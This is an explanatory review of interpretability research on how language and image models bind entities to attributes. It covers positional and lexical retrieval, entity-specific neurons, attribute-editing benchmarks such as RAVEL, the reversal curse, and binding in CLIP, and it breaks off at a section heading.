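Suppose queries and keys have only two numbers, each 1 or −1, the first for order and the second for content. When the places match, the product of the two order numbers is always 1, and when they differ it is −1. The products that involve content average the same in both cases, as long as content varies independently of order, so they cancel. The result is

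```
          order  content
order       2       0
content     0       0
```

and the single non-zero entry shows that the head compares order along one direction. In a real head the grid is much larger, and the number of independent directions that remain is the size of the subspace for that feature.

Lee and colleagues applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B with 3,000 prompts. Each prompt placed nine objects in nine boxes and asked which box held one of them. In the attention heads that found the right box reasonably often, order usually took up two or three dimensions and the identity of the object nine or ten. Swapping either the order components or the content components of two boxes' keys moved some of the attention from the right box to the other one. Swapping both moved most of it, while swaps in random subspaces of the same size had a negligible effect.

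A head therefore adds together evidence from order and content before selecting where to read. The two subspaces account for only part of the heads' scores. The method can also find only the features that researchers define in advance.

### Newer models rely more on content

The balance between the signals depends on how a model represents word order. Attention does not encode order by itself, so most models rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position in the text. This makes their dot product depend on the distance between two words. Older designs apply the same rotation at every layer, while many newer ones vary it, for example by omitting it from layers that can attend to the whole text.

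In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) repeated the patching test on 22 models from eight families, including Google's Gemma 4. They used lists of 20 groups and pooled the results of 29 tasks. Position accounted for the largest share of the answers that fitted one of the three predictions in all 13 models with uniform rotation. In the nine models with a mixed design, either lexical or reflexive retrieval had the largest share. Position's share ranged from 22% in the smallest Gemma 4 to 65% in Qwen2.5 72B.

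These models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared three small models that other researchers had trained on the same data with different designs. Restricting some layers to nearby words did not reduce the role of position. When the rotation was also removed from the remaining layers, the ratio of positional answers to lexical and reflexive ones fell from 0.30 to 0.14. The accuracy of a probe for an item's place in the list also fell, from 95% to 83%, while that of a probe for the object paired with the item stayed at 99%. But even the small model with uniform rotation relied mainly on lexical retrieval, so the design of the position code can't be the only influence.

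Relying on content makes similar entities harder to tell apart. In another test, each text contained four entries, each with a key of four words. When the keys had no words in common, the small model with uniform rotation found the right entry 97% of the time and the model with the mixed design 88%. When the keys shared two of their four words, the scores were 85% and 57%. If a model represents animals as sums of attributes, we would expect it to have similar trouble with species that share most of their attributes. A model that uses random labels would avoid this problem, so comparing results on lists of similar and dissimilar animals might help to distinguish the two kinds of code.

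### Order along two axes

When each person has several attributes, positional retrieval could use the grid of people and relations that Dai, Heinzerling and Inui found, which they call *cell-based binding*. To check whether the grid only reflected a repetitive template in which every person has the same relations in the same order, they wrote 13 patterns of text, some of which omitted different relations for different people. A linear fit still predicted the grid positions well, with an R² of around 0.95, where 1 would be perfect.

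They also moved the activation at an answer such as "Berlin" to thousands of points across the grid. The model gave "Berlin" its highest score when the activation lay inside the cell for that person and relation, and the score fell smoothly outside it. Disturbing activations along the grid's directions reduced accuracy sharply, while disturbing them along random directions had little or no effect.

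The questions in these tests took the form "like Sean to Perm, Jose to?", so the model had to infer the relation from an example. Dai and colleagues chose this form because a direct question would let the model match the question's wording to the text. This makes the experiment cleaner, but it also removes some of the cues that lexical retrieval could use, so the model may rely less on the grid when someone asks directly where Jose lives.

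### Traces of the previous entity

Retrieval from a list works because each item has its own activation. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) found in *Slot Machines* that a single activation can also contain information about more than one entity. They wrote 10,000 texts that each described eight characters, with four sentences per character that implied one of 15 traits, such as calm or brave. At the full stop after each sentence, they used a probe to predict the traits of all the characters described so far from a single activation in Qwen3-32B.

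Their probe consisted of several linear classifiers, which they call *slots*, and a router for each character that set the weight of each slot at each position. The researchers didn't specify what any slot was for. The probe's accuracy was 30% with one slot, 47% with two, and 56% with four, compared with about 7% for guessing.

One slot specialised in the character that the text was currently describing, and another in the character described just before. The two slots' weights had a correlation of only 0.11, so the slots read almost unrelated directions. If the text describes Alice and then Bob, the activation at a full stop in Bob's description therefore encodes his trait and Alice's along different directions. This resembles additive matrix binding, where the same property has a different direction for each object. It also creates the problem of echo features, because a researcher who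 finds a direction for "the previous character is tall" could easily mislabel it.

Bogdan and Lindsey tested whether the model uses this information by editing activations in short lists such as "Zed is strong. Alice is tall. Bob is cool." They edited either the activations at the words about Alice or the information about Alice in the activations at the words about Bob.

| Question | Effect of editing Alice's own words | Effect of editing the trace at Bob's words |
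|---|---|---|
| Who came after Alice? | Large | Clear |
| Do neighbouring characters have opposite traits? | No consistent effect | Clear |
| Is anyone tall? | Clear | Almost none |
| What is the tall character's name? | Clear | None |

A probe can read facts about Alice from the model's activations on the words about Bob. This information helps the model relate Bob to Alice, but for facts about Alice alone, the model uses its activations on the words about her.

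### Two bindings on one word

Bogdan and Lindsey also tried sentences that seem to force two bindings onto one word: "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." The model then had to complete a statement about what one of them prepares or consumes, which people find easy.

It is hard for a code that only adds vectors. If the activation at each object collects the words before it as a plain sum, "food" receives

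**Alice** + **prepares** + **Bob** + **consumes**,

and "drinks" receives

**Bob** + **prepares** + **Alice** + **consumes**.

The sums are identical, just as they were for the red square and the blue circle, so the model could only guess and would be right half the time. A model that recorded one person and verb for each object could answer half the questions and guess the rest, for a score of 75%. Bogdan and Lindsey therefore count only scores above 75% as success.

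On 400 such questions, Qwen3-32B barely beat chance. Much larger open models, including Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B, also often made mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently, and within each family the stronger model did better.

Two controls suggest the difficulty comes from the shared word. In one, each fact had its own sentence ("Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food."), and most models were nearly perfect. In the other, the object came first ("Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob"), so that a model could store each person's verb and object at that person's name. Models did much better on this version than on the original, although both mention the food only once.

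The models had to answer immediately, without writing out their reasoning. A model that can write it out will often restate the sentence as separate facts and avoid the problem. The test measures only answers, so how the successful models manage without this step is unknown. They might combine each person and verb into a single vector, much as a tensor product does, or keep two usable slots on the same word. They might also record one pair at "food" and the other at the full stop after it, in which case no word would hold two bindings.

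### When the facts change

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, found evidence that four Gemma and Llama models work out the effect of swapping two boxes' contents only when a question requires it. If Box R contains a rabbit and Box S a sock, and the text then swaps their contents, the models appear to leave the original pairings in place instead of updating them immediately.

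In Gemma 2 9B, patching the activation at the end of the swap instruction mainly affected the answer about one box. Patching the activation just before the answer had a stronger effect and worked whichever box the question named. The model seems to carry information about the swap forward and apply it at the end. It then retrieves the sock from the sentence that first mentioned it.

A small share of the model's attention heads is enough for most of this tracking. When the researchers kept only 38 of the 672 heads active and replaced the output of the rest with averages, the model answered 89% of the questions correctly, compared with 100% for the full model. Random sets of 38 heads scored 34%, about what guessing among three boxes would give.

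Oh and Demberg also tested whether the heads that determine where the model reads work by matching binding IDs. They changed the ID in the query, the IDs in the keys, or both, and counted how often the heads' attention moved mainly to the other pair.

| Edit in Gemma 2 9B | Share of cases in which attention switched |
|---|---|
| Random direction | 6% |
| Query | 47% |
| Keys | 31% |
| Query and keys | 12% |

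Editing both sides nearly canceled the effect, as expected if the heads' attention depends on whether the two sides match. But each single edit failed to switch the attention in more than half the cases, so the estimated IDs are probably only part of what the heads compare. In the Llama models, editing the keys produced most of the effect, and editing both sides did not cancel it. The two model families appear to share the overall strategy but differ in the details.

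Other studies also found that models delay this work. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* tested CodeLlama-13B on texts about objects being put into boxes, removed and moved. At the last word of the prompt, probes trained to identify which box held each object were right less than 30% of the time, compared with about 12% for guessing. Probes trained to identify only whether an object was in the box named in the question were right nearly 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When an object is removed, the models seem to attach a tag that suppresses the object's name in general, instead of detaching the object from a particular box. The researchers used this to predict errors, which they then found in the models' answers.

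*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) gave two entities different colours and tried to read the colours from the activation at one of them. That entity's own colours were only slightly easier to read than the other's, by 0.07 in a Qwen model and 0.09 in a Pythia model, and the difference disappeared within about 16 filler sentences. Here too, the models appear to retrieve the colours from the original statement as needed.

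### Rivals or parts of one system

Positional, lexical and reflexive retrieval look like parts of one system. They contribute to the same scores, and order and content feed into the same attention heads. In ordinary text they also point to the same answer. For example, the second person's drink is both the second drink and the drink stored with that person's name. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made position agree with one of the other two signals, Gemma 2 2B consistently gave the answer that both signals indicated.

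The signals conflict only because researchers make them disagree. A 20% share for position in the middle of a list means that position determines the answer in about a fifth of these artificial conflicts, but it could still contribute to many of the other answers. Removing position from the formula reduced its fit to about 0.67, regardless of what the question asked for. The signals also interact. A lexical signal is stronger when it points near the place that position indicates, and weaker when it points near the target of the reflexive signal.

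How the grid and the slots relate to the other codes is less certain. One axis of the grid represents the order of the people, so it may be the same signal that positional retrieval uses. The slots work differently. When the text turns from Alice to Bob, Alice moves from the "current" slot to the "previous" one, whatever her place in the list. The studies used different texts and mostly different models, so we can't tell from them how much these codes overlap.

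Nearly all the texts were also templates, which make order an unusually reliable cue. Each person appears once, in the same grammatical role, next to the fact the question asks about. In ordinary prose, a person may be mentioned again as "she" or "the doctor", and two facts about one person can be pages apart. Gur-Arieh and colleagues made their texts somewhat more like ordinary prose by mixing 12 phrasings and adding filler sentences. Varying the phrasing made no real difference. With 10,000 tokens of filler, however, the lexical signal weakened, and the positional signal almost vanished for the first half of the list, apart from the first group. The balance between the signals could be different again in a novel or a long conversation.

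The choice of entities may matter too. A lexical key made from "Ann" or "Box R" may contain little more than the word itself, while one made from "Paris" or "elephant" could also include stored facts about the entity.

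## Does a model store an entity's identity apart from the facts about it?

In the experiments on binding tags, Alice and Bob had only the properties that the prompt gave them. But a language model learns facts about Paris in training, so it can output the city's country or language even when the prompt doesn't include them. The name "Paris" might first produce a signal that only identifies the city, which later layers use to look up the facts. Or the name might produce a representation of the facts directly.

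### One neuron per entity

In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for single neurons that respond to one entity. They call these neurons *entity cells*, after the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to a person's grandmother. Each neuron in their study has a read direction and a write direction, like the pieces in parameter decomposition.

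They took 200 popular entities, including countries, people and films, and put each into phrases such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". They recorded every neuron's value at the last token of the name (a token is a word or part of a word), and standardised it against its values on 399 general prompts. They then ranked the neurons by

*S* = (mean of *z*)² / (standard deviation of *z*),

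where *z* is the standardised value. A neuron with values of 9 and 11 on two prompts has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, so it scores 100. One with values of 2 and 18 has the same mean but scores only 12.5. The neuron with the highest score became the candidate for that entity.

This score doesn't compare the entity with other entities, so a neuron that responds to every president could rank first for Trump. Yona and colleagues also used only two prompts per entity, and with more than 500,000 neurons to choose from, some will look stable by chance. The ranking therefore only produces candidate neurons, and the evidence comes from what happened when the researchers changed them.

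The clearest results came from Qwen2.5-7B, where the top neuron for 99% of the entities was in the first six of the model's 28 layers. Most misspellings and rephrasings of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron as the correct name. "FBI" shared a neuron with the bureau's full name, and "Paris" had the same neuron in several languages and scripts.

The researchers suppressed a neuron by multiplying its value by a negative number. With a factor of −3, the model's recall of facts about Obama fell from 1 to 0.12, on a scale they anchored to its answers about unfamiliar names. Its recall of facts about Trump stayed at 0.996, so the neuron doesn't represent American presidents in general. Of the 200 candidate neurons, 131 had a similarly specific effect.

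They also activated neurons in questions that didn't name the entity. They replaced the name with a placeholder, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", set the activation at "X" to an average over many entities, and then switched on one entity's neuron. The test used 109 questions for which a right answer was among the model's five most likely next tokens when the question included the real name.

| Activation at "X" | Right answer in the top five |
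|---|---|
| Average entity only | 1.8% |
| Average entity plus another entity's neuron | 1.8% |
| Average entity plus the right neuron | 63.3% |

One neuron worked almost as often as five, for 41 of the 79 entities in this test compared with 42. The researchers chose the strength separately for each entity, up to 200 times its usual distance from the average, and they acknowledge that this may make the results look better than a fixed strength would.

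### Weaker results in other models

Yona and colleagues repeated the tests on six other models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a version of the same model further trained to follow instructions, had the same top neuron for 190 of the 200 entities. Qwen3-8B also had its candidate neurons in early layers, but changing them had weaker effects. Far fewer neurons passed the tests in models outside the Qwen family.

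| Model | Passed the suppression test (of 200) | Also passed the activation test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |

In the four models from other families, the top neuron stayed the same only 30 to 50% of the time when the form of the name changed. In OLMo-7B, suppressing a neuron also damaged recall about the entity used for comparison. These models may still have identity signals, because a direction spread over hundreds of neurons would serve the same function but would not show up in a ranking of single neurons. But not every language model has entity cells like those found in Qwen2.5-7B.

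Even in Qwen2.5-7B, a neuron is not always specific to one entity. The published list of all 200 contains three pairs that share a top neuron: Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, Japan and the Empire of Japan, and Troy and Helen of Troy. The names in each pair end in the same word, where the researchers took their measurements. But a shared last word can't fully explain the shared neuron, since Mexico and New Mexico have different neurons. The Madrid neuron passed the suppression test for both the city and the club, so the model depends on it for facts about either one and must use something else to tell them apart.

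### Recovering a name from an activation

Studying whole activations avoids relying on single neurons. In *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) tested whether a model can write out an entity's full name from one activation. For "Eiffel Tower", they would take the activation at the last token of "Tower" in some layer and feed it back into the same model as if it were an input word. After it, they added a vector trained to make the model produce the name, using a different vector for each layer. They did not change the model.

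The best models reproduced up to 65% of the names exactly. The names came from a standard collection of labelled sentences, and 87% had at least two tokens, so the last token was rarely the whole name. When the researchers trained new vectors to recover random three-token sequences from the last token, the model Phi-2 recovered only 9% of them. Phi-2 therefore seems to combine the parts of a name into one vector in a way it doesn't for arbitrary text. A name's frequency in a large collection of training text mattered more than its number of tokens.

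Phi-2's score rose from 64% to 93% when it also had access to the original sentence and could copy the name from it. Its score on random sequences was only 19% even then. Models can apparently find where a name starts and ends much better than they can copy three tokens on request.

The test measures the spelling of a name, which isn't quite the identity of the thing named. Morand and colleagues counted an error if the original text had "NYC" and the model wrote "New York City". An activation could also hold all the letters of a name without holding any information about the entity it names. Averaging the input vectors of a name's tokens, before the model had processed them, was enough to recover 51% of the names, though the order was sometimes lost, as when "ITALY" came out as "YALIT".

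Another of their experiments comes closer to separating identity from facts. They used 50 examples to train a linear map from a landmark's vector to its country's vector. With the activation at the last token as input, the map produced the right country for 74% of new landmarks. Averaging over all the tokens of the name, or passing the activation through a layer trained to make the name easier to recover, improved recovery of the name but made the country predictions less accurate. So the vector that best encodes an entity's name is not the one that carries the most facts about it. Averaging probably has this effect because it brings back the spelling of the earlier tokens and dilutes what the model had computed by the last one.

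Sometimes the decoded name isn't in the text. When Phi-2 was given "The City of Lights iconic landmark", its activation at "Lights" decoded to "Paris" in a late layer, and its activation at "landmark" decoded to "Eiffel Tower" in the last layer. These activations must contain more than spelling, but they could still identify Paris through facts about it.

### Moving Paris to Japan

If a model stores each fact about Paris separately, it should be possible to change one without changing the others. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) turned this into a standard test with thousands of entities, including 3,552 cities. In an example from *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a successful edit would make a model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French.

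The researchers first use some method to find the part of the activation that is supposed to encode a city's country. They run the model on a text about Tokyo, copy only that part into the activation at "Paris", and let the model complete two prompts:

- "Paris is in the country of" should now give Japan. The *cause score* is the share of such cases in which the answer changes to the other city's value.
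- "People in Paris speak" should still give French. The *isolation score* is the share of cases in which the answer stays the same, averaged over all the attributes that the edit was not meant to change.

The final score is the average of the cause and isolation scores. A score of 50% is poor, because an edit that does nothing gets 100% for isolation and about zero for cause. Copying the entire activation does poorly on isolation instead, because it replaces the language along with the country.

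In 2024, Huang and colleagues compared several methods on Llama2-7B, averaging over five types of entity.

| Method | Score on new entities | Score on new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

DAS searches for a subspace by making swaps, checking the answers, and adjusting the subspace until the target attribute changes as it should. The multi-task version also trains the subspace to keep other answers unchanged. The sparse autoencoder learned its dictionary from ordinary text, without any training on swaps, and the researchers then chose the entries that best predicted each attribute. It scored slightly lower than making no swap at all would have.

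For some pairs of attributes, every method that used labelled examples failed to separate the two. Country and language were among the hardest pairs, so the Paris example is close to the worst case. Language and continent were easier to separate.

### Sparse autoencoders on the same test

In *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) tried an easier version with only two attributes, country and continent, and 40 cities with single-token names. They compared four public autoencoders with the model's own neurons, which need no dictionary. The neurons scored about 70%. The best autoencoder, from OpenAI, roughly matched them, and the other three did worse. Even without an edit, replacing an activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction made GPT-2 get some of the countries and continents wrong.

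DAS scored about 95% in the early layers, but this may not mean that GPT-2 encodes a city's country and continent in separate subspaces there. Chaudhary and Geiger tested DAS on new pairings of the same 40 cities it was trained on, so it might have found directions that group these particular cities by country, even if the model had only an arbitrary label for each city at that point.

Newer autoencoders have helped a little. Karvonen and colleagues tested more than 200 and got the best RAVEL scores from *Matryoshka* autoencoders, which learn broad and narrow features together. Scores also tended to rise when more than 400 entries could be active at once, many more than is usual. The researchers suspect that a tighter limit forces several concepts into one entry, as in the red triangle problem. *C²R* (2026) trained autoencoders with an extra penalty for splitting one feature over several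 entries, and they scored about the same on RAVEL as ordinary ones.

*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, November 2026) reports scores for two small models from 2024. It compares earlier results with the paper's own method, which learns a subspace from the model's answers without needing the correct ones. The table gives each method's score in its best layer.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B: continent | Country | Language | Llama 3.1 8B: continent | Country | Language |
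|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random subspace | 62 | 51 | 55 | 62 | 51 | 57 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 72 | 56 | 59 | 72 | 57 | 57 |
| Selected neurons | 71 | 65 | 58 | 80 | 59 | 64 |
| Muratore and Mathis | 80 | 60 | 64 | 77 | 63 | 67 |
| DAS | 85 | 67 | 70 | 83 | 64 | 70 |

The random subspace shows how much of each score a method could get with an arbitrary subspace. It probably changes very little, and its score rises when both cities have the same answer, which happens more often with continents than with countries. The autoencoder scores 0 to 10 points above this baseline, and DAS scores 13 to 23 points above it.

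A good average can hide a failure. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) examined a subspace for language that multi-task DAS had found in Llama 3.1 8B. On held-out swaps, it gave the right result only 14.3% of the time. (This isn't comparable with the 70% above, because half the cases behind that figure required no change.) Grouping the cities by which swaps succeeded produced an English-speaking group and a Spanish-speaking group, with about 98% success within each. But swaps between cities that share a language should change nothing, so they are easy to get right. Swaps between languages mostly failed. Li and colleagues conclude that the subspace isolated language from other attributes only by losing most of the information about language.

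None of these scores directly measures whether the model stores an identity for Paris separately from the facts about it. A perfect score would show that each fact has its own place in the activation, which would also be true if the model stored only the facts.

The change in results across layers is more informative. In the early layers of Llama2-7B, multi-task DAS could not find a subspace for country that worked on cities outside its training set. From layer 8 it could, and the isolation score then rose from 0.5 to 0.8 by layer 16. We would expect this if the early activation contained an arbitrary label for each city and the model added the facts later, because an arbitrary label for Oslo would not resemble the one for Bergen. The pattern also fits the early position of the entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B. A simpler explanation is that the early layers are still combining the pieces of the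 name.

### One person with two codes

A model that learns "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone" often can't answer "Who is Mary Stone's husband?" Researchers call this the *reversal curse*. This failure would be surprising if the model used the same signal for Mary Stone wherever she came up. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, propose that the model has two signals for her, one that forms in the lower layers when it reads her name and another that forms in the upper layers when it is about to produce her name as the answer. In their account, learning the fact links the signal for reading Tom's name to the signal for producing Mary's. The reversed question activates the signal for reading Mary's name, which isn't part of that link.

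They tested this with small models trained from scratch on invented facts. For one set of entities, the training data contained every fact in both directions, so that the models could learn the general rule that one direction implies the other. For another set, the data contained each fact in only one direction, and they tested the models on the other.

In the first experiment, the entities had no names, and the model learned a single vector for each one in training. The models handled reversed facts well, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.81 to 0.98 (a right answer ranked first counts as 1, ranked second as ½, and so on). The researchers then gave every entity a two-token name, like a first name and a surname, with each token shared by ten entities. Accuracy on reversed facts fell to 0.0%, regardless of the model's depth.

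The standard design can therefore learn the rule when each entity comes with a ready-made identity, but fails when the model has to build one from a name. To find out why, Wang and Sun trained models to predict the vector that their own lower layers compute when they read the answer's name, instead of the name itself. This pushes the two codes for an entity together. These models learned reversal, but they did worse when they were deeper or when entities shared name tokens with more other entities.

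They attribute the remaining errors to interference in training. Let **p**₁ and **p**₂ be the vectors for two people, **h**₁ and **h**₂ the patterns of neurons that produce them, and **g**₁ and **g**₂ the gradients, which indicate how each vector should change. After one training step of size η, the first vector changes by

Δ**p**₁ = −η [(**h**₁·**h**₁) **g**₁ + (**h**₁·**h**₂) **g**₂].

The second term comes from the other person. If the overlap **h**₁·**h**₂ is half of **h**₁·**h**₁, a lesson about the second person moves the first person's vector half as far as an equally strong lesson about the first. People with similar names tend to have overlapping patterns, so learning facts about one also shifts the other's vector.

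Replacing part of the lower layers with a memory that stores a separate vector for each name removed this overlap and greatly improved the results. Adding the same memory to an ordinary model had no effect, so the mismatch between the two codes had to be removed first.

These experiments are good evidence that training on names doesn't automatically produce one identity that works in every role. They are less direct evidence about large models, because they repaired small models and didn't compare the codes inside a model trained on ordinary text. The repairs also required knowing in advance where each entity's vector would form, and the memory treated every name as a different entity.

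The result suggests a gap in the tests of entity cells. Yona and colleagues asked questions that mention Obama and checked the answers, but they didn't test whether the same neuron helps the model produce "Obama" as the answer to a question that describes him. If suppressing the neuron had no effect there, it would represent Obama only when the model reads about him, and the model would need a different code to give him as an answer.

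### A label or a cluster of facts?

Suppose the Paris neuron responds to "Paris" in every language. Its write direction is still a single fixed vector. That vector could be an arbitrary label, which later layers use to look up France, French and the Seine. Or it could be a sum of directions for *in France*, *French-speaking* and *on the Seine*, like the elephant in Bushnaq's thought experiment that is only a sum of attributes. Either way, suppressing the neuron would damage recall about Paris, and activating it at "X" would bring the facts back.

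The Paris neuron's position in the second layer doesn't settle whether it represents the city's identity or facts about the city. The model has done little processing by that layer, so the neuron is less likely to be responding to facts the model has just looked up. But the input vector for the word "Paris" is learned in training and may already encode that Paris is French and a city. The neuron could be detecting that combination, which the name would also produce in other spellings and languages.

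The alias tests change the name but keep the facts, so they still need a control that keeps the name and changes the facts. Researchers could train Qwen2.5-7B on texts in which Paris is no longer the capital, lies on another river and has a different language, until the model answers accordingly. They would then check whether the same neuron still ranks first for Paris, whether suppressing it removes the new facts, and whether activating it at "X" produces them. If the neuron's write direction had stayed the same and activating it now produced the new facts, it would be working as a label. If activating it still produced the old facts, or if another neuron had replaced it, the original neuron was probably tied to the facts.

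Two results come close to this control, but neither provides it. First, 190 of the top 200 neurons survived the training that turned Qwen2.5-7B into its Instruct version, but that training was not meant to change what the model knows about Paris or Obama. Second, Yona and colleagues changed the model's answer about Obama's spouse by adding a trained vector to the activation at his name, while trying to preserve six other facts, such as his birthplace and his party. They tried this on one fact about one person and didn't report whether the Obama neuron still worked as before with the new fact.

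Changing a single fact would be a weak test. If a representation is the sum of fifty equal attributes, replacing one with an unrelated attribute leaves a 98% overlap with the original, so the activation of a neuron that detects the whole cluster would barely change. The strongest test would swap the facts about two cities, so that the model describes Paris as it once described Tokyo and vice versa, and then check whether each neuron responds to the name or the description.

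## How image models record which colour belongs to which shape

A language model can keep each word in its own vector and link the vectors with tags, but an image model that compresses a whole picture into one vector has to use that vector to record which colour belongs to which shape. CLIP, the best-known model of this kind, long seemed not to record this at all.

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of two networks called *encoders*. One turns a picture into a vector, and the other turns a caption into a vector of the same length. The cosine similarity of the two vectors measures how well the caption fits the picture. Training adjusts both encoders on large batches of captioned pictures so that each picture's vector is closer to its own caption's vector than to those of the other captions in the batch.

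CLIP is trained to match images with captions, a task that rarely requires binding. The caption "a red square and a blue circle" appears among captions about dogs, kitchens and football matches, and hardly ever alongside "a blue square and a red circle", so a list of the things in the picture is usually enough to pick the right one. By 2023 several groups had found that CLIP behaved as if it used only such a list, and they called it a "bag of words" model.

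Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, repeated the usual test, in which CLIP chooses between the right caption and one with the attributes swapped. On three sets of computer-generated two-object scenes, CLIP was right 56%, 51% and 50% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Binding within pictures and within captions

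That test compares a picture with a caption, so the fault could lie in either encoder or in the comparison. Koishigarina and colleagues therefore tested each encoder separately. For each shape, they trained one linear probe to predict its colour from the picture's vector and another to predict it from the caption's vector. On new scenes from CLEVR, a standard set of rendered solids in eight colours, the picture probes were right 96% of the time and the caption probes 100%. On a set of rendered animals, the figures were 95% and 100%.

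A probe could name a cube's colour correctly half the time without any record of the pairing, because a bag of concepts containing red, blue, cube and sphere narrows the colour to two options. The roughly 12% expected from guessing among eight colours is therefore too low a baseline. The researchers trained control encoders from scratch to report which attributes were present without linking them to objects. Probes on these encoders reached 66% for pictures and 85% for captions, so the encoders kept some information about the pairing even though their training didn't require it. CLIP's lead over this control is large for pictures and more modest for captions.

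With more objects in the scene, the caption probes stayed above 80%, while the picture probes fell from about 90% to about 60%.

Another test resembled Treisman's search for a green T. Each picture showed green spheres and red cubes, and half the pictures also contained one red sphere. A linear classifier on CLIP's picture vectors detected the red sphere with over 80% accuracy in scenes of up to 35 objects, while CLIP's own matching of pictures to captions stayed at chance. The classifier's success doesn't prove that the vectors record which colour belongs to which shape, because a bag of concepts that kept exact counts could also pass the test. Pictures without the red sphere have equal numbers of red things and cubes, while pictures with it have one more red thing than cubes.

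### Repairing the match with one matrix

A picture's vector and its caption's vector can both record which colour belongs to which shape without affecting their cosine similarity. Suppose the third number in the picture's vector is 1 for a red square with a blue circle and −1 for a blue square with a red circle, and the caption's vector has the same code in its *fourth* number. If the picture's fourth number and the caption's third are both zero, the code contributes nothing to the dot product, so the right caption and the swapped one get the same score. A matrix that moves the caption's fourth number into third place gives the right caption the higher score without adding any information.

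Koishigarina and colleagues trained a matrix of this kind. They multiplied each caption's vector by it before comparing the result with the picture's vector, used captions with swapped attributes as the wrong answers, and left both encoders unchanged. The matrix has about 590,000 numbers, compared with 428 million in CLIP. Accuracy at choosing between the correct and swapped captions rose from 50–58% to 94–97%. The probe directions for pictures and captions also became more similar, with cosine similarity rising from 0.09–0.20 to 0.65–0.78.

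The gain was smaller on photographs. On a benchmark that swaps the attributes of two things in a photograph, the matrix raised accuracy from 63% to 69%, and retraining all of CLIP on swapped captions raised it to 71%. The matrix also made CLIP slightly worse at recognising single objects.

These results show that the information is there, but not that the two encoders combine colour and shape in the same way. CLEVR has only 24 kinds of coloured solid, and a 768-by-768 matrix can map up to 768 independent vectors to any targets, so the matrix could have learned to align red cubes, blue cubes and so on separately. The researchers say that they were testing binding, not generalisation to new combinations. The probes don't test that generalisation either. A probe for the cube's colour can't output "purple" unless its training included purple cubes, so it was tested on new scenes but only on cube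 colours it had already seen.

### Scenes as sums of objects

In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) averaged the vectors of all scenes that contain a given object, such as a red cube. The other objects differ from scene to scene, so their contributions mostly average out and leave a vector for "red cube", called its *object component*. They then tested how well the sum of two object components reproduces the vector of a scene with both objects. The table gives the share of variation that these sums explain, first with one component per object and then with a separate component for each object's two possible positions in the scene.

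| Encoder | One component per object | Separate components by position |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, captions | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| CLIP, pictures of animals | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| DINOv2, pictures of animals | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Untrained, captions | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| Untrained, pictures of animals | 0.47 | 0.53 |

Researchers can also use the components to edit a scene's vector. In essentially every CLEVR test where the original scene's two objects shared neither colour nor shape, subtracting "red cube" and adding "green cube" gave a vector whose nearest neighbour was the intended scene. When the objects shared a colour or a shape, this happened only 38% of the time, probably because the components of a red cube and a red sphere overlap, so removing one also removes part of the other.

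If each object component were only the sum of its colour and shape, such as **red** + **square**, a red square and a blue circle would again have the same sum as a blue square and a red circle. The object components must contain something more for their sum to distinguish the two scenes. To test whether they do, Uselis and colleagues computed a concept component for red by averaging all scenes with anything red in them, and did the same for every other colour and kind. They then subtracted either the concept components or the object components from each scene's vector and trained new linear probes on what was left. The scores below are for probes on CLIP's picture vectors. A scene counts as right only if the probe ranks everything present above everything absent.

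| Subtracted from the vector | Concepts | Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Concept components | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Object components | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Object components with shuffled labels | 0.86 | 0.92 |

The near-zero scores are less impressive than they seem. After the average for red is removed, scenes with red things no longer differ on average from the rest, so a linear probe has little to find. The average for "red cube" contains red and cube as well as their combination, so removing it was bound to lower both scores. The score of 0.85 is more informative, because it means that most of the information about which colour goes with which kind is still readable after the separate signals for colour and kind are removed. In captions, the object score fell only from 1.00 to 0.99.

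The success of linear probes suggests that the vector has signals for combinations of colour and shape, not only for where each colour and each shape is. Signals for "red on the left" and "cube on the left" would together determine the pairing, but a linear probe couldn't read it from them. The cube is red if both signals are on or both are off, and no weighted sum of the two separates those cases from the others.

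These signals are present even in an image encoder with random weights. Subtracting the concept components cut its concept score from 0.76 to 0.06 but its object score only from 0.71 to 0.66, much the same pattern as in CLIP. Several layers of random nonlinear arithmetic already leave traces of which properties occurred together, and CLIP's training on captions made those traces easier to read.

### Predicting the code for a new combination

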